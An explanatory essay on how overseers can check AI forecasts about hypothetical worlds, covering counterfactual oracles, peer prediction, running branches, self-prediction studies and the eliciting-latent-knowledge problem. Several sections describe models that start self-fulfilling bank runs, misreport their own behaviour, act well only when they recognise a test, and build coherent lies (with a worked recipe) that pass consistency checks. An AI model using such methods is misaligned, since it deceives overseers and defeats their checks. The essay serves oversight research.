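Publishing a forecast is also an intervention. Let f(p) be the probability of an event once people have read a forecast of p. A forecast of p is self-fulfilling if f(p) = p. The payment system that engineers might repair had no self-fulfilling forecast, while the bank whose savers might withdraw their money had more than one.

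Suppose the bank has a 30% chance of failing if the model forecasts 30%, but a forecast of 99% would start a run and raise the chance to 99%. The overseer couldn't call either forecast a lie. The expected Brier penalty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the first and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the second, so a model that optimizes only its score would forecast 99% and start the run.

People may see what is happening and still be unable to stop it. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, an investor who reads that the market will fall does best by selling, even if every investor would prefer it to rise. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, give the example of prediction markets on whether a particular person will find a partner, where a low price might suggest a hidden flaw and put off potential partners.

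### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

An AI system that does nothing except answer questions is known as an oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle" that has nothing to gain from a self-fulfilling forecast. It works as follows:

1. The model gives its answer, and a random draw decides whether anyone will read it.
2. Usually, the operators shut the model down with a reward of zero and then read the answer.
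3. Occasionally, the draw erases the answer before anyone sees it. An automatic system keeps a record, waits for the outcome and rewards the model under a proper scoring rule.

The model's expected reward is therefore

probability of erasure × expected score when nobody reads the answer

An unread forecast can't change the outcome, so the model does best to report the probability of the event in a world where nobody reads its forecast. If a bank would have a 25% chance of failing in that world, the best report is 25%. A forecast of 99% might still start a run on the bank if people read it, but the model gets no reward in episodes where its forecast is read.

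*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) shows the same thing with causal diagrams. When the overseer scores answers that people have read, a path leads from the answer to the state of the world and from there to the reward. In a counterfactual oracle, the reward depends instead on a second copy of the world in which nobody reads the answer, which removes that path.

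Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, company number i made a profit of 26 − i. If people read it, the profit was 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would otherwise have made 6, a forecast of 6 raised the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A small neural network learned to forecast each company's profit using only the episodes with erased answers.

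The network's error fell to zero in those episodes but not in the others, because there it kept forecasting 6 for a company that went on to make 7.8. A network trained on published forecasts would have learned to forecast 10.5, the only forecast that comes true when published (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5).

This gives the overseer a rare chance to check a counterfactual forecast. Once she reads an answer, she can't observe what would have happened if nobody had read it, but the episodes in which answers were erased are a random sample of worlds where nobody did. If the model bluffs, it will score worse in those episodes, as it would with any other forecast.

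The method has several drawbacks. With a 1% chance of erasure, the overseer has to ask about 10,000 questions to get 100 scores. The outcome also has to occur in the erased episodes. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that a model will give useful answers about whether a treatment works only if doctors test the treatment after an erasure. And if the first answer is erased, the overseer can't ask a second model the same question, because the first model may then forecast a world in which people read the second model's answer. Rubi and Johannes think operators who want an answer will be tempted to ask again, perhaps in different words.

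The incentive to report honestly is also weak for a model that has goals besides its reward. If the overseer scores only 1% of its answers, a false report adds very little to its expected penalty, and the model may accept that increase to influence the people who read the other 99%. Rubi and Johannes compare this to someone who is asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight. The question is about a fictional world, but the person may choose an answer that will impress their friends in the real world.

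Self-fulfilling forecasts can return if there are two counterfactual oracles. In another of their examples, OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will read its own forecast but expects people to read the other's. Suppose two such oracles make forecasts about the company that would make 6, and investors react to whichever forecast they see. If the second oracle forecasts 6, the first should forecast 7.8. The second should then forecast 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 7.8 = 8.88, and so on until both forecast 10.5.

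### Describing a world instead of creating one

The overseer can erase an answer, but she can't create a world in which there was a nuclear war in 2020 or nobody ever built an AI system. To ask about such a world, she has to describe it to the model and rely on the model to interpret the description as she intended. Hubinger and colleagues examine what could go wrong even if the model gives an honest prediction of what would follow.

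The main concern is that a model may explain an improbable description in a way the overseer did not want. Suppose a model thinks there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that it is in a simulation whose operators can fake anything it observes. The overseer describes an event that has a one-in-a-million chance of happening by ordinary means. If the operators were certain to stage that event, the odds would be 100 to 1 that the description came from a simulation, and the model would forecast what the operators will do next. These odds depend heavily on how likely the operators are to choose this event. If they would stage it only one time in a thousand, the ordinary explanation is ten times as likely as the simulation.

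The model could also take the description for fiction, or for a prompt that someone invented to get an answer. When Hubinger and colleagues asked a GPT-3.5 model whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, it often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted when they had an earlier date. A model that takes a description for fiction will predict how the story continues, which may be a poor guide to how events would unfold.

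The imagined world may also contain other AI systems. An exceptionally strong game of chess would almost certainly have been played by humans in 1990 and by computers in 2022. Similarly, if the overseer asks what brilliant safety research will appear next year, a model may conclude that an AI wrote it, possibly one trying to deceive its readers. There may also be other predictors whose published forecasts affect events, as in the semiconductor example.

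Hubinger and colleagues consider a version of the erasure method in which the overseer only has to describe a world. People commit to ignoring the model's output whenever a quantum random number generator produces a certain number, and the overseer asks about a world in which it did. That world is improbable, but nothing strange needs to have happened in it. But the model might suspect that someone had tampered with the generator, and other predictors would still be operating. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the overseer probably has to ask about a world without any powerful AI. Rubi and Johannes point out that such a world is too different from ours for forecasts about it to answer some questions, such as which policies would delay the development of advanced AI.

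### When the condition contradicts the data

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system that would explain data and estimate probabilities without having goals of its own. They too suggest asking it about a world in which its answers have no effect. But they warn that the laws of probability give no answer if the imagined situation contradicts what the model already knows.

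The problem arises even in the two-day weather example. On Sunday, the model could get its 60% forecast for Tuesday after a wet Monday by dividing 0.18 by 0.30. By Monday night, the model has data showing that Monday was dry, so both numbers are now 0 and the same division gives 0 / 0.

Coherence tests can't help when the condition has probability 0. The COND rule then requires only that 0 times the conditional forecast equals 0, so a forecast of 5%, 60% or 95% would satisfy it. Bengio and colleagues worry that a model could use this freedom to influence its readers without doing any worse on its training objective. They recommend avoiding contradictory questions and having a second copy of the system judge whether an answer would do harm if people saw it.

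The overseer can remove the contradiction by interpreting "if Monday had been wet" in one of two ways, which may lead to different answers. She can tell the model to set aside everything it learned after Sunday. A wet Monday would then suggest that a storm front had arrived, so the answer would again be 60%. Or she can ask what would have happened if someone had made it rain on Monday by seeding the clouds, with everything else unchanged. There would still be no storm front, so the answer should be closer to the 20% that the model gave for Tuesday after a dry Monday.

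### A predictor with no stake in its answers

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on Scientist AI, treats publishing the forecast as an intervention in a causal model, like the rule that the lab always delays. This replaces the earlier approach of imagining that nobody reads the forecast. The overseer can then ask how likely the bank is to fail if the system publishes 30%, and how likely if it publishes 99%, and both questions have definite answers.

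If several forecasts would make themselves true, ordinary program code, separate from the predictor, chooses among them by explicit rules that people can inspect. For the bank, the rule might be to publish the forecast that leads to less harm, which is 30%. If no forecast would make itself true, the code can publish one that comes close.

The predictor learns only from a fixed set of data. Its developers must not reward it for what happens after it publishes a forecast, or use those results to choose between versions of it. They can add the results to the data for a later system, but only as ordinary observations. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit behind the research, contrasts this with today's assistants, which learn to choose answers based on their consequences because developers train them to please users.

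The training data also separate facts from claims. If a website says that the Earth is flat, the data record only that the website said so, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. The overseer can then ask whether something is true without getting a prediction of what people would say about it.

Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

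chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

They group all possible predictors by how well each one meets the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is small because a predictor would have to understate risks in a coordinated way across many questions to cause serious harm. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards such coordination.

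Neither of these arguments is a proof, and the paper gives requirements for separating facts from claims but not a finished method. The result is about hidden goals, so it doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. An overseer also can't use it to tell whether a model that someone else trained in the usual way is honest.

### Scoring answers against other answers

Even when no outcome will settle a question, the overseer can compare a model's answer with those of other forecasters. Reciprocal scoring scores forecasters on how well they predict another group's answers. A self-resolving market closes at a random moment and pays earlier traders as though the last forecast were correct. Both methods can reward honesty if each forecaster expects the others to seek and find the truth.

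Scores based on other models' answers can also penalize a forecaster for having better evidence than the others. Suppose a model has good evidence that a cancelled product would have had only a 10% chance of causing an accident, but predicts that other models will report 40%. If the penalty is the squared distance from the other models' answer, the model can expect a penalty of 0.3² = 0.09 for reporting 10% and none for reporting 40%.

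Peer prediction reduces this problem by rewarding an answer for the information it provides about other answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested a version on language models. A third model, called the expert, estimates how likely another participant is to give the answer it gave, both before and after reading the answer under test. The score is

ln(probability after reading) − ln(probability before reading)

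The answer scores ln 2 ≈ 0.69 if it raises the expert's estimate from 40% to 80%, and −0.69 if it misleads the expert and lowers the estimate from 40% to 20%. An answer that repeats what everyone already says scores low, because an estimate of 90% can rise only to 100%, which scores 0.11.

Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium has a higher expected payoff. If their starting beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when there are enough participants and experts with a representative range of beliefs.

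Qiu and colleagues' experiments used about 37,000 questions in mathematics, science, law and other subjects. The questions had known answers, but the scoring method did not use them. The researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, to give deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. Further training on peer-prediction scores restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert was about sixty times smaller than the model.

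Another test used pairs of identical models, with one told to answer honestly and the other to deceive. The honest model scored higher on 80% of questions with one small expert, but on only 44%, worse than chance, with a different pair and expert. The method generally worked better when the expert was much weaker than the models it was scoring. A weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so it relies on what it reads, and a misleading answer harms its estimates more.

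Peer prediction can reward agreement on a falsehood. In one test with four copies of Llama, a single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones, but when two or three copies were deceptive, they scored higher. With a much weaker expert, the honest copies scored higher when the group was evenly split, but results were mixed when three copies were deceptive. The method is more than a majority vote, though, since it also worked in a test with three honest and three deceptive models from different families.

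The correlation between a model's peer-prediction score and its accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Counterfactual questions about politics or business seem closer to the humanities and general knowledge than to mathematics, so the scores may be of little help in judging which model is right.

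Models can agree on something false without conspiring. Those that learned from the same articles may have picked up the same mistakes, and each one's answer then helps the expert predict the others. If several models treat the question about the lab's delays as conditional, they will all say 22%, and peer prediction may reward them all.

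## Checking hypothetical forecasts by running the branch

Models can all keep giving the same false answer as long as no outcome contradicts it. For some hypothetical questions, the overseer can easily produce the outcome. She can run a program on an input that no user has typed, carry out a small experiment that nobody had planned, or give an AI model a prompt it would not otherwise have received.

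The person checking the model asks it for forecasts on many branches, such as what a program would print for each of 100 inputs. Once the model has given its final answers, she draws a few branches at random, runs them and scores the forecasts. If the draw were available to the model in advance, it could work out those answers and make up the rest. Because any branch might be drawn, a proper scoring rule rewards honesty on all of them, as it does when a decision maker randomises her actions.

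Running branches also removes much of the protection that the impossibility result gave bluffers. A program without random steps has one output for each input, so the overseer can insist on a definite answer and reject a forecast of 50%. If the outcome is partly random, she can run the same branch many times. The results are like tosses of a coin whose bias the model had to state, which is one of the cases where Pomatto showed that a test can work.

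Suppose a model forecasts that it would reveal a password in 5% of conversations of a certain kind, but the true rate is 35%. If the overseer runs 30 of these conversations and rejects the forecast when the password leaks in six or more, she catches the error about 98% of the time. She would wrongly reject a correct forecast of 5% about 0.3% of the time.

### How many branches to run

Let r be the share of branches the overseer runs, e the chance that running a branch exposes a bluff, and n the number of bluffed forecasts. Each bluff escapes with probability 1 − re, so if the bluffs are independent,

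chance of at least one exposure = 1 − (1 − re)^n

With r = 5%, e = 30% and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.985^100 ≈ 78%, although she runs only about five branches. Doubling either the share she runs or the number of forecasts raises it to about 95%.

The forecasts aren't independent if they have a common source. Suppose the model answers all 100 questions with one rule of thumb, which has a 30% chance of being wrong on every question and is otherwise right on every question. Each forecast still has a 30% chance of being false, but the chance that she exposes a false one can't exceed 30%, however many branches she runs.

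The formula also counts only the forecasts that the model made up. A model that knows nothing has to make up all 100, but a misreporter can falsify the one that matters and answer the other 99 truthfully. Even if running that branch would certainly expose the lie, the overseer would catch it only 5% of the time.

Volunteer computing projects, which send parts of a large calculation to strangers' computers, face a similar problem. Sarmenta, in *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*, assumes that a saboteur falsifies each result independently with probability s. The project checks each result with probability q and discards all of a worker's results if it finds a false one. If the saboteur returns n results, the expected fraction that are false and survive is roughly s(1 − qs)^n. With 100 results and a 5% checking rate,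 a saboteur does the most damage by falsifying about 20% of them. At that rate, it escapes detection about 37% of the time, and about seven false results survive on average. An overseer who has already acted on an AI's forecasts is worse off than the project, because she can't undo her decisions.

She also can't extend the 78% to branches that the model knows she will never run, because r is zero for those.

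### Forecasts of the model's own behaviour

An overseer can often run the branch very cheaply when the forecast is about what the model itself would do with a different input. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this in *Would this change your answer?*. Their AI investigator finds an odd behaviour, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and samples 30 responses to each version in the main tests. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a function with parameters called "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30. An investigation costs about $1 to $2.

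A model could even run the branch itself. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models overwhelmingly failed to estimate what they would have decided in a counterfactual state. The researchers let the models query a copy of themselves that had not seen the biasing information, so they could see what they would actually have decided.

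A model may forecast its own behaviour accurately without self-knowledge, because AI models behave alike and another model might have forecast it just as well. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) therefore trained one model to predict its own responses to hypothetical prompts and a second model to predict the first model's responses from records of its behaviour. Llama 70B predicted its own responses correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o predicting Llama's. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its forecasts changed too. But the method failed on long outputs, and models predicted their own sycophancy (their tendency to tell users what they want to hear) no better than other models did.

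*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) found a similar advantage without special training. Across four tasks, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). In one task, models had to name a particular one of the first ten words of a response they had not yet given, without writing out any reasoning. The ten models listed were right between 38% and 60% of the time.

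The advantage nearly vanishes when the forecast covers behaviour across many situations. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used nine evaluations of behaviour such as sycophancy, reward hacking and lying under pressure. They tested twelve model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, each with and without reasoning. For each evaluation, they measured how often a model showed a given behaviour under different conditions and asked it to forecast those rates. The table gives the average correlation between forecast and behaviour.

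| Source of the forecast | Given a description | Given the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Predicting a model's behaviour from the average measured behaviour of the other models, without using any model's answers, gave a correlation of 0.53. When Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's answers with every model's behaviour, the answers matched the behaviour of the model that gave them only slightly better than that of the others (0.27 against 0.25). Frontier models showed no clear improvement in self-knowledge.

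These results may be compatible with the earlier ones. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model computes something about its next response while reading the prompt, whereas no single computation contains its rate of misconduct over hundreds of situations. An overseer usually wants to know the rate. But Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage in self-prediction even for single prompts. They trained two small models to forecast whether an edit would change a response, and each learned to predict the other as accurately as itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence for privileged self-access mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that even when models predict themselves best, this doesn't show that they are explicitly aware of how they process information.

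A self-forecast can also change the behaviour it describes. In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) had ten models describe themselves, then measured how closely other models matched their choices on 110 questions after reading the descriptions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, unrelated models scored about 0.89 without a description, and reading one brought no average improvement. A list of the described model's actual answers raised the score to about 0.96. A fresh copy of the described model scored 0.979 without the description but only 0.918 after reading it. An overseer should therefore run the branch on a copy that hasn't seen the forecast. Blandfort and Pawar found a similar side effect in training. Teaching a model to predict itself from its own record also changed its behaviour, so its forecasts partly described the model as it was before.

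### Explanations as forecasts

An explanation also implies forecasts. If a model's explanation is that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) use the term "counterfactual simulatability" for how well an explanation lets someone predict the model's answers to changed inputs. On yes-or-no questions, the answers readers inferred from GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's explanations matched the models' actual answers about 80% of the time. Explanations that people found more convincing were no more reliable for predicting those answers.

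A figure of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how well readers would have done with no explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure the share of the remaining errors that an explanation removes:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 0.06 / 0.20 = 30% of the errors. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases drawn mostly from real records, such as two heart patients who differ in one or two respects. Five other models made the predictions. The share of errors removed ranged from 11% to 37%.

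A model's own explanations did 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points better than explanations from models of other families that had given the same answer. This is evidence of some self-knowledge, but most of the gain came from information an outsider could also supply. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

Some errors are unavoidable because models answer partly at random. Even a predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have had a gain of only 78%. The actual gain was 36%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

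How much explanations help depends on who is predicting and how the researchers change the questions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weak AI judge but only about 15 for a stronger one, which already predicted better without them. An overseer with her own capable model may therefore learn less from explanations than these averages suggest.

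Training can improve explanations, but perhaps only for the kind of question used in training. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) rewards a model when its written reasoning helps a simulator predict its answers to changed inputs. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this brought a gain of 35 points on questions with a planted hint, but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. Karvonen and colleagues' own training, in which the model makes a yes-or-no forecast about each edit, generalized better. The trained models forecast new kinds of cases about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from the transcript alone.

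### Ignorance or misreporting

Running a branch can show that a self-forecast was wrong without showing why. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures, which implied that it would also go straight if the sexes were swapped. When the researchers swapped them, the model chose to swerve and kill the men. It may have hidden a preference for sparing women, or it may not have known that it had one.

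Looking at many errors together can help show whether models are concealing bias. If they were, their explanations should mislead most often when sex or race changes. In Mayne and colleagues' income-prediction task, changing sex or race made no difference to the rate of misleading explanations, but changing education raised it considerably. The researchers conclude that models mainly struggle to describe how they use the most relevant facts.

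Other errors look less innocent. On questions where a high rate would be harmful, Blandfort and Pawar's models forecast rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. In a test of whether models misuse tools under pressure, models' forecasts about themselves did not correlate with their behaviour, because they nearly always denied that they would misuse the tools. Their forecasts about AI agents in general correlated with it at 0.26. So the models had some relevant knowledge that they left out of forecasts about themselves. But they also gave blanket denials when asked about another named model, which suggests a habit of speech more than an effort to protect themselves.

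An overseer needs evidence about what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve before calling a false forecast deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, contrast an opossum that plays dead by instinct with a poker player who bluffs because of what an opponent will think. A model that learned in training to say "I would never do that" may be more like the opossum. Beliefs are just as hard to establish. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. They think the instruction may have changed what Gemini believed. A forecast it then gave about "itself" could be sincere but about the wrong model.

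Smith and colleagues recommend changing a model's circumstances and observing how its behaviour responds. To check a model's forecast of its own behaviour, the overseer could tell it in one setting that a low forecast will get it approved for a task, and in another that a high one will, then run the branch in both. If the measured rate is 30% each time but the forecast moves from 5% to 50%, the model is probably misreporting. If it forecasts 5% both times, ignorance or habit is more likely, though a model that recognised the comparison could also keep its answer fixed. Blandfort and Pawar varied the incentives but could not fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

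### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave well only when it thinks someone is testing it. Suppose it would leak the password in 20% of real conversations but never in a test. It forecasts 0%, the overseer runs 1,000 test conversations, and the password never leaks. The forecast is true of the conversations she ran, so e is zero in the formula and running more branches doesn't help.

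Smith and colleagues found signs that models can tell test prompts from real ones. They asked several Google models whether prompts from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, resembled prompts from real use. Larger and newer models mostly rated them unconvincing, and nearly all the models rated prompts from real applications as more plausible. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro what job the writer of a MASK prompt most likely had, it often answered AI safety researcher. The questions themselves may have prompted the suspicion, so the answers don't show that a model suspects a test while doing a task. Blandfort and Pawar had no way to detect such suspicion either, and they warn that it could explain why some frontier models almost never misbehaved in their tests.

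The overseer could disguise the test by inventing situations similar to the one she cares about, but then she is no longer running the same branch. When Blandfort and Pawar did this, the models' behaviour in the invented situations correlated with their behaviour in the original ones at only 0.14 on average. Karvonen and colleagues instead start mostly from real users' conversations and change a detail, which should make the test harder to recognise. But ordinary conversations seldom include the high-stakes situations where an overseer most needs to know what a model would do.

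## How an ignorant or dishonest model can stay coherent

When an overseer can't carry out a scenario to see what happens, she can still check whether the model's forecasts about it fit its other forecasts. But coherence requires only that the forecasts come from one probability distribution, which need not match the truth or the model's beliefs. An ignorant model can pass this check by inventing a distribution, and a dishonest one by altering the distribution it believes.

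### Coherent ignorance

A bluffer that starts with a complete theory never contradicts itself, because it derives every answer from that theory. The random theories that defeat tests based on outcomes are coherent for this reason. Andrews and Sarkar mention a forecaster who is certain that all stocks will rise by exactly 150%, a forecast that is absurd but perfectly coherent.

Even a model that answers 50% to every question passes most checks. NEGATION holds because 50% and 50% add up to 100%, PARAPHRASE holds because every wording gets the same answer, and EXPEVIDENCE holds because 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Paleka and colleagues point out these three, and the same answers also satisfy CONSEQUENCE, AND, OR and ANDOR. On these seven rules, o1-mini failed between 18% and 65% of its checks, so it did worse than a model that always answers 50%.

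The COND check detects this bluff. If A has a 50% chance and B has a 50% chance given A, the probability of both should be 25%, but the model gives 50%. The arbitrage metric is 0.069, about seven times the threshold for failure. BUT and CONDCOND also detect the bluff.

The bluffer can easily fix this by treating every basic event as a separate toss of a fair coin:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
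| A | 50% |
| B given A | 50% |
| A and B | 25% |
| B but not A | 25% |
| A or B | 75% |
| A, B and C | 12.5% |

These answers satisfy all ten rules. If A implies B, the bluffer can suppose that B needs one coin to land heads and A needs both that coin and a second one to land heads, which makes A 25% likely and B 50%. It has to recognise how the events in a question are related, which takes skill with language but no knowledge of the subject. It doesn't need to remember its earlier answers, so asking the questions in separate queries won't make its answers inconsistent.

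Comparing the coin-tosser's forecasts with outcomes would show that it is a poor forecaster. Its Brier score on basic events is always 0.25, compared with 0.185 for GPT-4o-mini on Paleka and colleagues' news questions. An overseer might also notice that conditions never change its forecasts, so it gives the same chance of rain on Tuesday whether or not it rains on Monday. But a bluffer with some general knowledge would use base rates and plausible connections between events, and its invented figures could be just as coherent.

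Extra information can make a model less coherent. When Andrews and Sarkar told GPT-OSS-120B which company's stock it was forecasting, its forecasts became slightly less coherent. Adding a news headline about the company made them much less coherent. Instructions for turning past returns into a forecast also reduced coherence. A model that reassesses the evidence in each query may therefore look less coherent than one that ignores the evidence.

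Closely linked questions are harder for a model that improvises. In another test, the researchers kept the number of questions fixed but chose some sets in which several events added up to another event in the set. This raised the guaranteed profit per dollar staked by about 0.001 for questions about two stocks and 0.002 for questions about two days. The coin-tosser would pass whether or not the events added up in this way.

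### A coherent lie

Suppose a model has studied a large group of similar payment systems. It believes that 40% of them have a certain flaw, that a flawed system has a 50% chance of failing this year, and that a sound one has a 10% chance. The overall chance of failure is therefore 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%. Its goal is to make the overseer think the flaw is rare.

If she asks only how common the flaw is and how many systems will fail, the model can answer 10% and 26%, because no rule connects those two numbers. If she also asks for the chance of failure with and without the flaw, EXPEVIDENCE connects all four forecasts, so the model has to change at least one of the others to stay coherent.

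| Story | Flawed | Failure if flawed | Failure if sound | Failure overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's true beliefs | 40% | 50% | 10% | 26% |
| First lie | 10% | 50% | 10% | 14% |
| Second lie | 10% | 50% | 23.3% | 26% |
| Third lie | 20% | 90% | 10% | 26% |

The first lie leaves both conditional forecasts unchanged, so the overall forecast has to fall to 14%. The overseer can detect this from ordinary outcomes, since about 26 of 100 systems should fail, not the 14 that the forecast implies. If she rejects the forecast when 21 or more systems fail, she catches the lie about 90% of the time and would reject a correct forecast of 14% only about 4% of the time.

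In the second lie, the model keeps the overall forecast at 26% but attributes the extra failures to systems without the flaw. Counting failures across all systems no longer helps, but she can count them among systems in which engineers have already ruled out the flaw. Of 60 such systems, about 6 should fail, whereas the false forecast is 14. If she rejects the forecast when eight or fewer fail, she catches this lie about 86% of the time, again with about a 4% risk of rejecting a correct forecast.

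The third lie passes both tests because it makes the flaw seem rarer but more likely to cause failure. To expose it, she needs some systems she knows are flawed. If the lie were true, nine out of ten of them would fail, but only about five will. The model can't exaggerate much further, because to claim that only 10% of systems are flawed, it would have to give a flawed system a 170% chance of failing.

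If the overseer can check the overall failure rate and both conditional rates, the share of flawed systems follows:

share flawed = (overall rate − rate if sound) / (rate if flawed − rate if sound) = (26 − 10) / (50 − 10) = 40%

Conditional forecasts raise the expected penalty for a lie when the forecasts an evaluator can check determine the number the model wants to hide, or at least narrow its range. If she can't check one of the forecasts needed for this, the model can adjust that forecast to fit its lie. For instance, if she never learns which systems are flawed, she can score only the overall forecast, so a second lie told to keep the forecasts consistent adds nothing to the model's expected penalty.

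The second and third lies use a general method, in which the model tells the truth about everything the overseer will observe and lies about what it indicates. Under the model's true beliefs, a system that fails has a 77% chance of having had the flaw (0.20 / 0.26), and one that survives has a 27% chance (0.20 / 0.74). The second lie changes these figures to 19% and 7%. The model could pick any other two probabilities, calculate its remaining forecasts from them and stay coherent, so no coherence check can rule out a lie about something the overseer never observes.

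The recipe also suggests where to look for traces of a lie. If engineers examine 26 failed systems, they should find the flaw in about 20, whereas the second lie predicts 5. The third lie predicts 18, which is close to 20, so surviving systems are a better test of it. About 20 of the 74 survivors should have the flaw, but the third lie predicts only 2.

These tests need outcomes from many similar systems, so they can't catch a model that tells any of these stories about a unique system its developer has scrapped.

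A dishonest model can keep its forecasts coherent with one line of arithmetic, so checking for inconsistency, which Fluri and colleagues hoped would catch lies, looks weak here. The model would find it harder to keep a large network of facts consistent, especially if it didn't know which ones the overseer could check.

### Saying what people would believe

A model can also give coherent false answers without planning a lie. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions. Another part, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on simple cases where they are confident of the answer.

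Two different reporters could do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" puts what the predictor has inferred into human terms. A "human simulator" gives the answer a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would mislead a person, for example if a thief has taken the diamond and made the camera show a picture of it. The translator would then output that the diamond is gone, while the simulator would output that it is still there. If people mislabel any of the training cases, the simulator scores better because it copies their mistakes.

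The simulator's answers are as coherent as the beliefs it imitates. An overseer could ask for the chance that the diamond is there, the chance that the camera will show it, and the chance of one given the other. If the simulator computes all three from the same model of a person's beliefs, they will be consistent.

Christiano and colleagues consider adding consistency checks to the reporter's training. A bad reporter would then need a strategy for looking consistent, and they suspect that one always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. People usually need something more to choose between consistent stories, such as a preference for simple explanations that have worked before. The strategy might also take little computation, since it depends mostly on how people think and need not become harder as the predictor becomes more complex. Christiano and colleagues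 call this argument "very far from watertight" and accept that some check might make honest translation much easier than cheating.

Checking for variety in the answers has a similar weakness. A human simulator keeps saying that the diamond is there, so developers might reward reporters whose answers vary more. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could get around this by using the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to pick a possible world that fits the video, then answering every question as if that world were real. Its answers would vary from one video to the next, but its answers about any one video would never contradict each other.

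A conditional question can distinguish the two reporters if it concerns an observation more reliable than the video. The overseer could ask what a guard would find by opening the case by hand, and sometimes send one to check. A simulator that relies on the video will wrongly predict that the guard finds the diamond. But if the overseer uses many such inspections in training, the simulator may learn to predict what the guards will believe, and it could still mislead her about anything the guards can't see.

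### Questioning separate copies

An overseer can also question copies of a model separately, as police question suspects in different rooms. Cross-examination in AI debate works this way. Two copies of a model argue for different answers, and a judge picks the winner. Either debater may question an earlier copy of its opponent, which has not seen how the argument continued, and show the judge the reply.

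Suppose a debater claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, because there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. There are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7); the debater has counted 5 twice. When its opponent challenges one half of the claim, the debater can choose whichever meaning of "between" makes that half true. A copy of the debater from before the challenge can't fit its answer to the half being challenged, so it has to commit to one meaning. If "between 5 and 10" excludes 5, the second half is false. If it includes 5, the two ranges overlap and the total is wrong.

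The same method can catch a model that improvises its forecasts. If the overseer points out that the model's figures for the payment systems don't add up, the model may raise its estimated failure rate for sound systems to make the figures consistent. A copy that hasn't seen the conversation has no reason to give the higher estimate.

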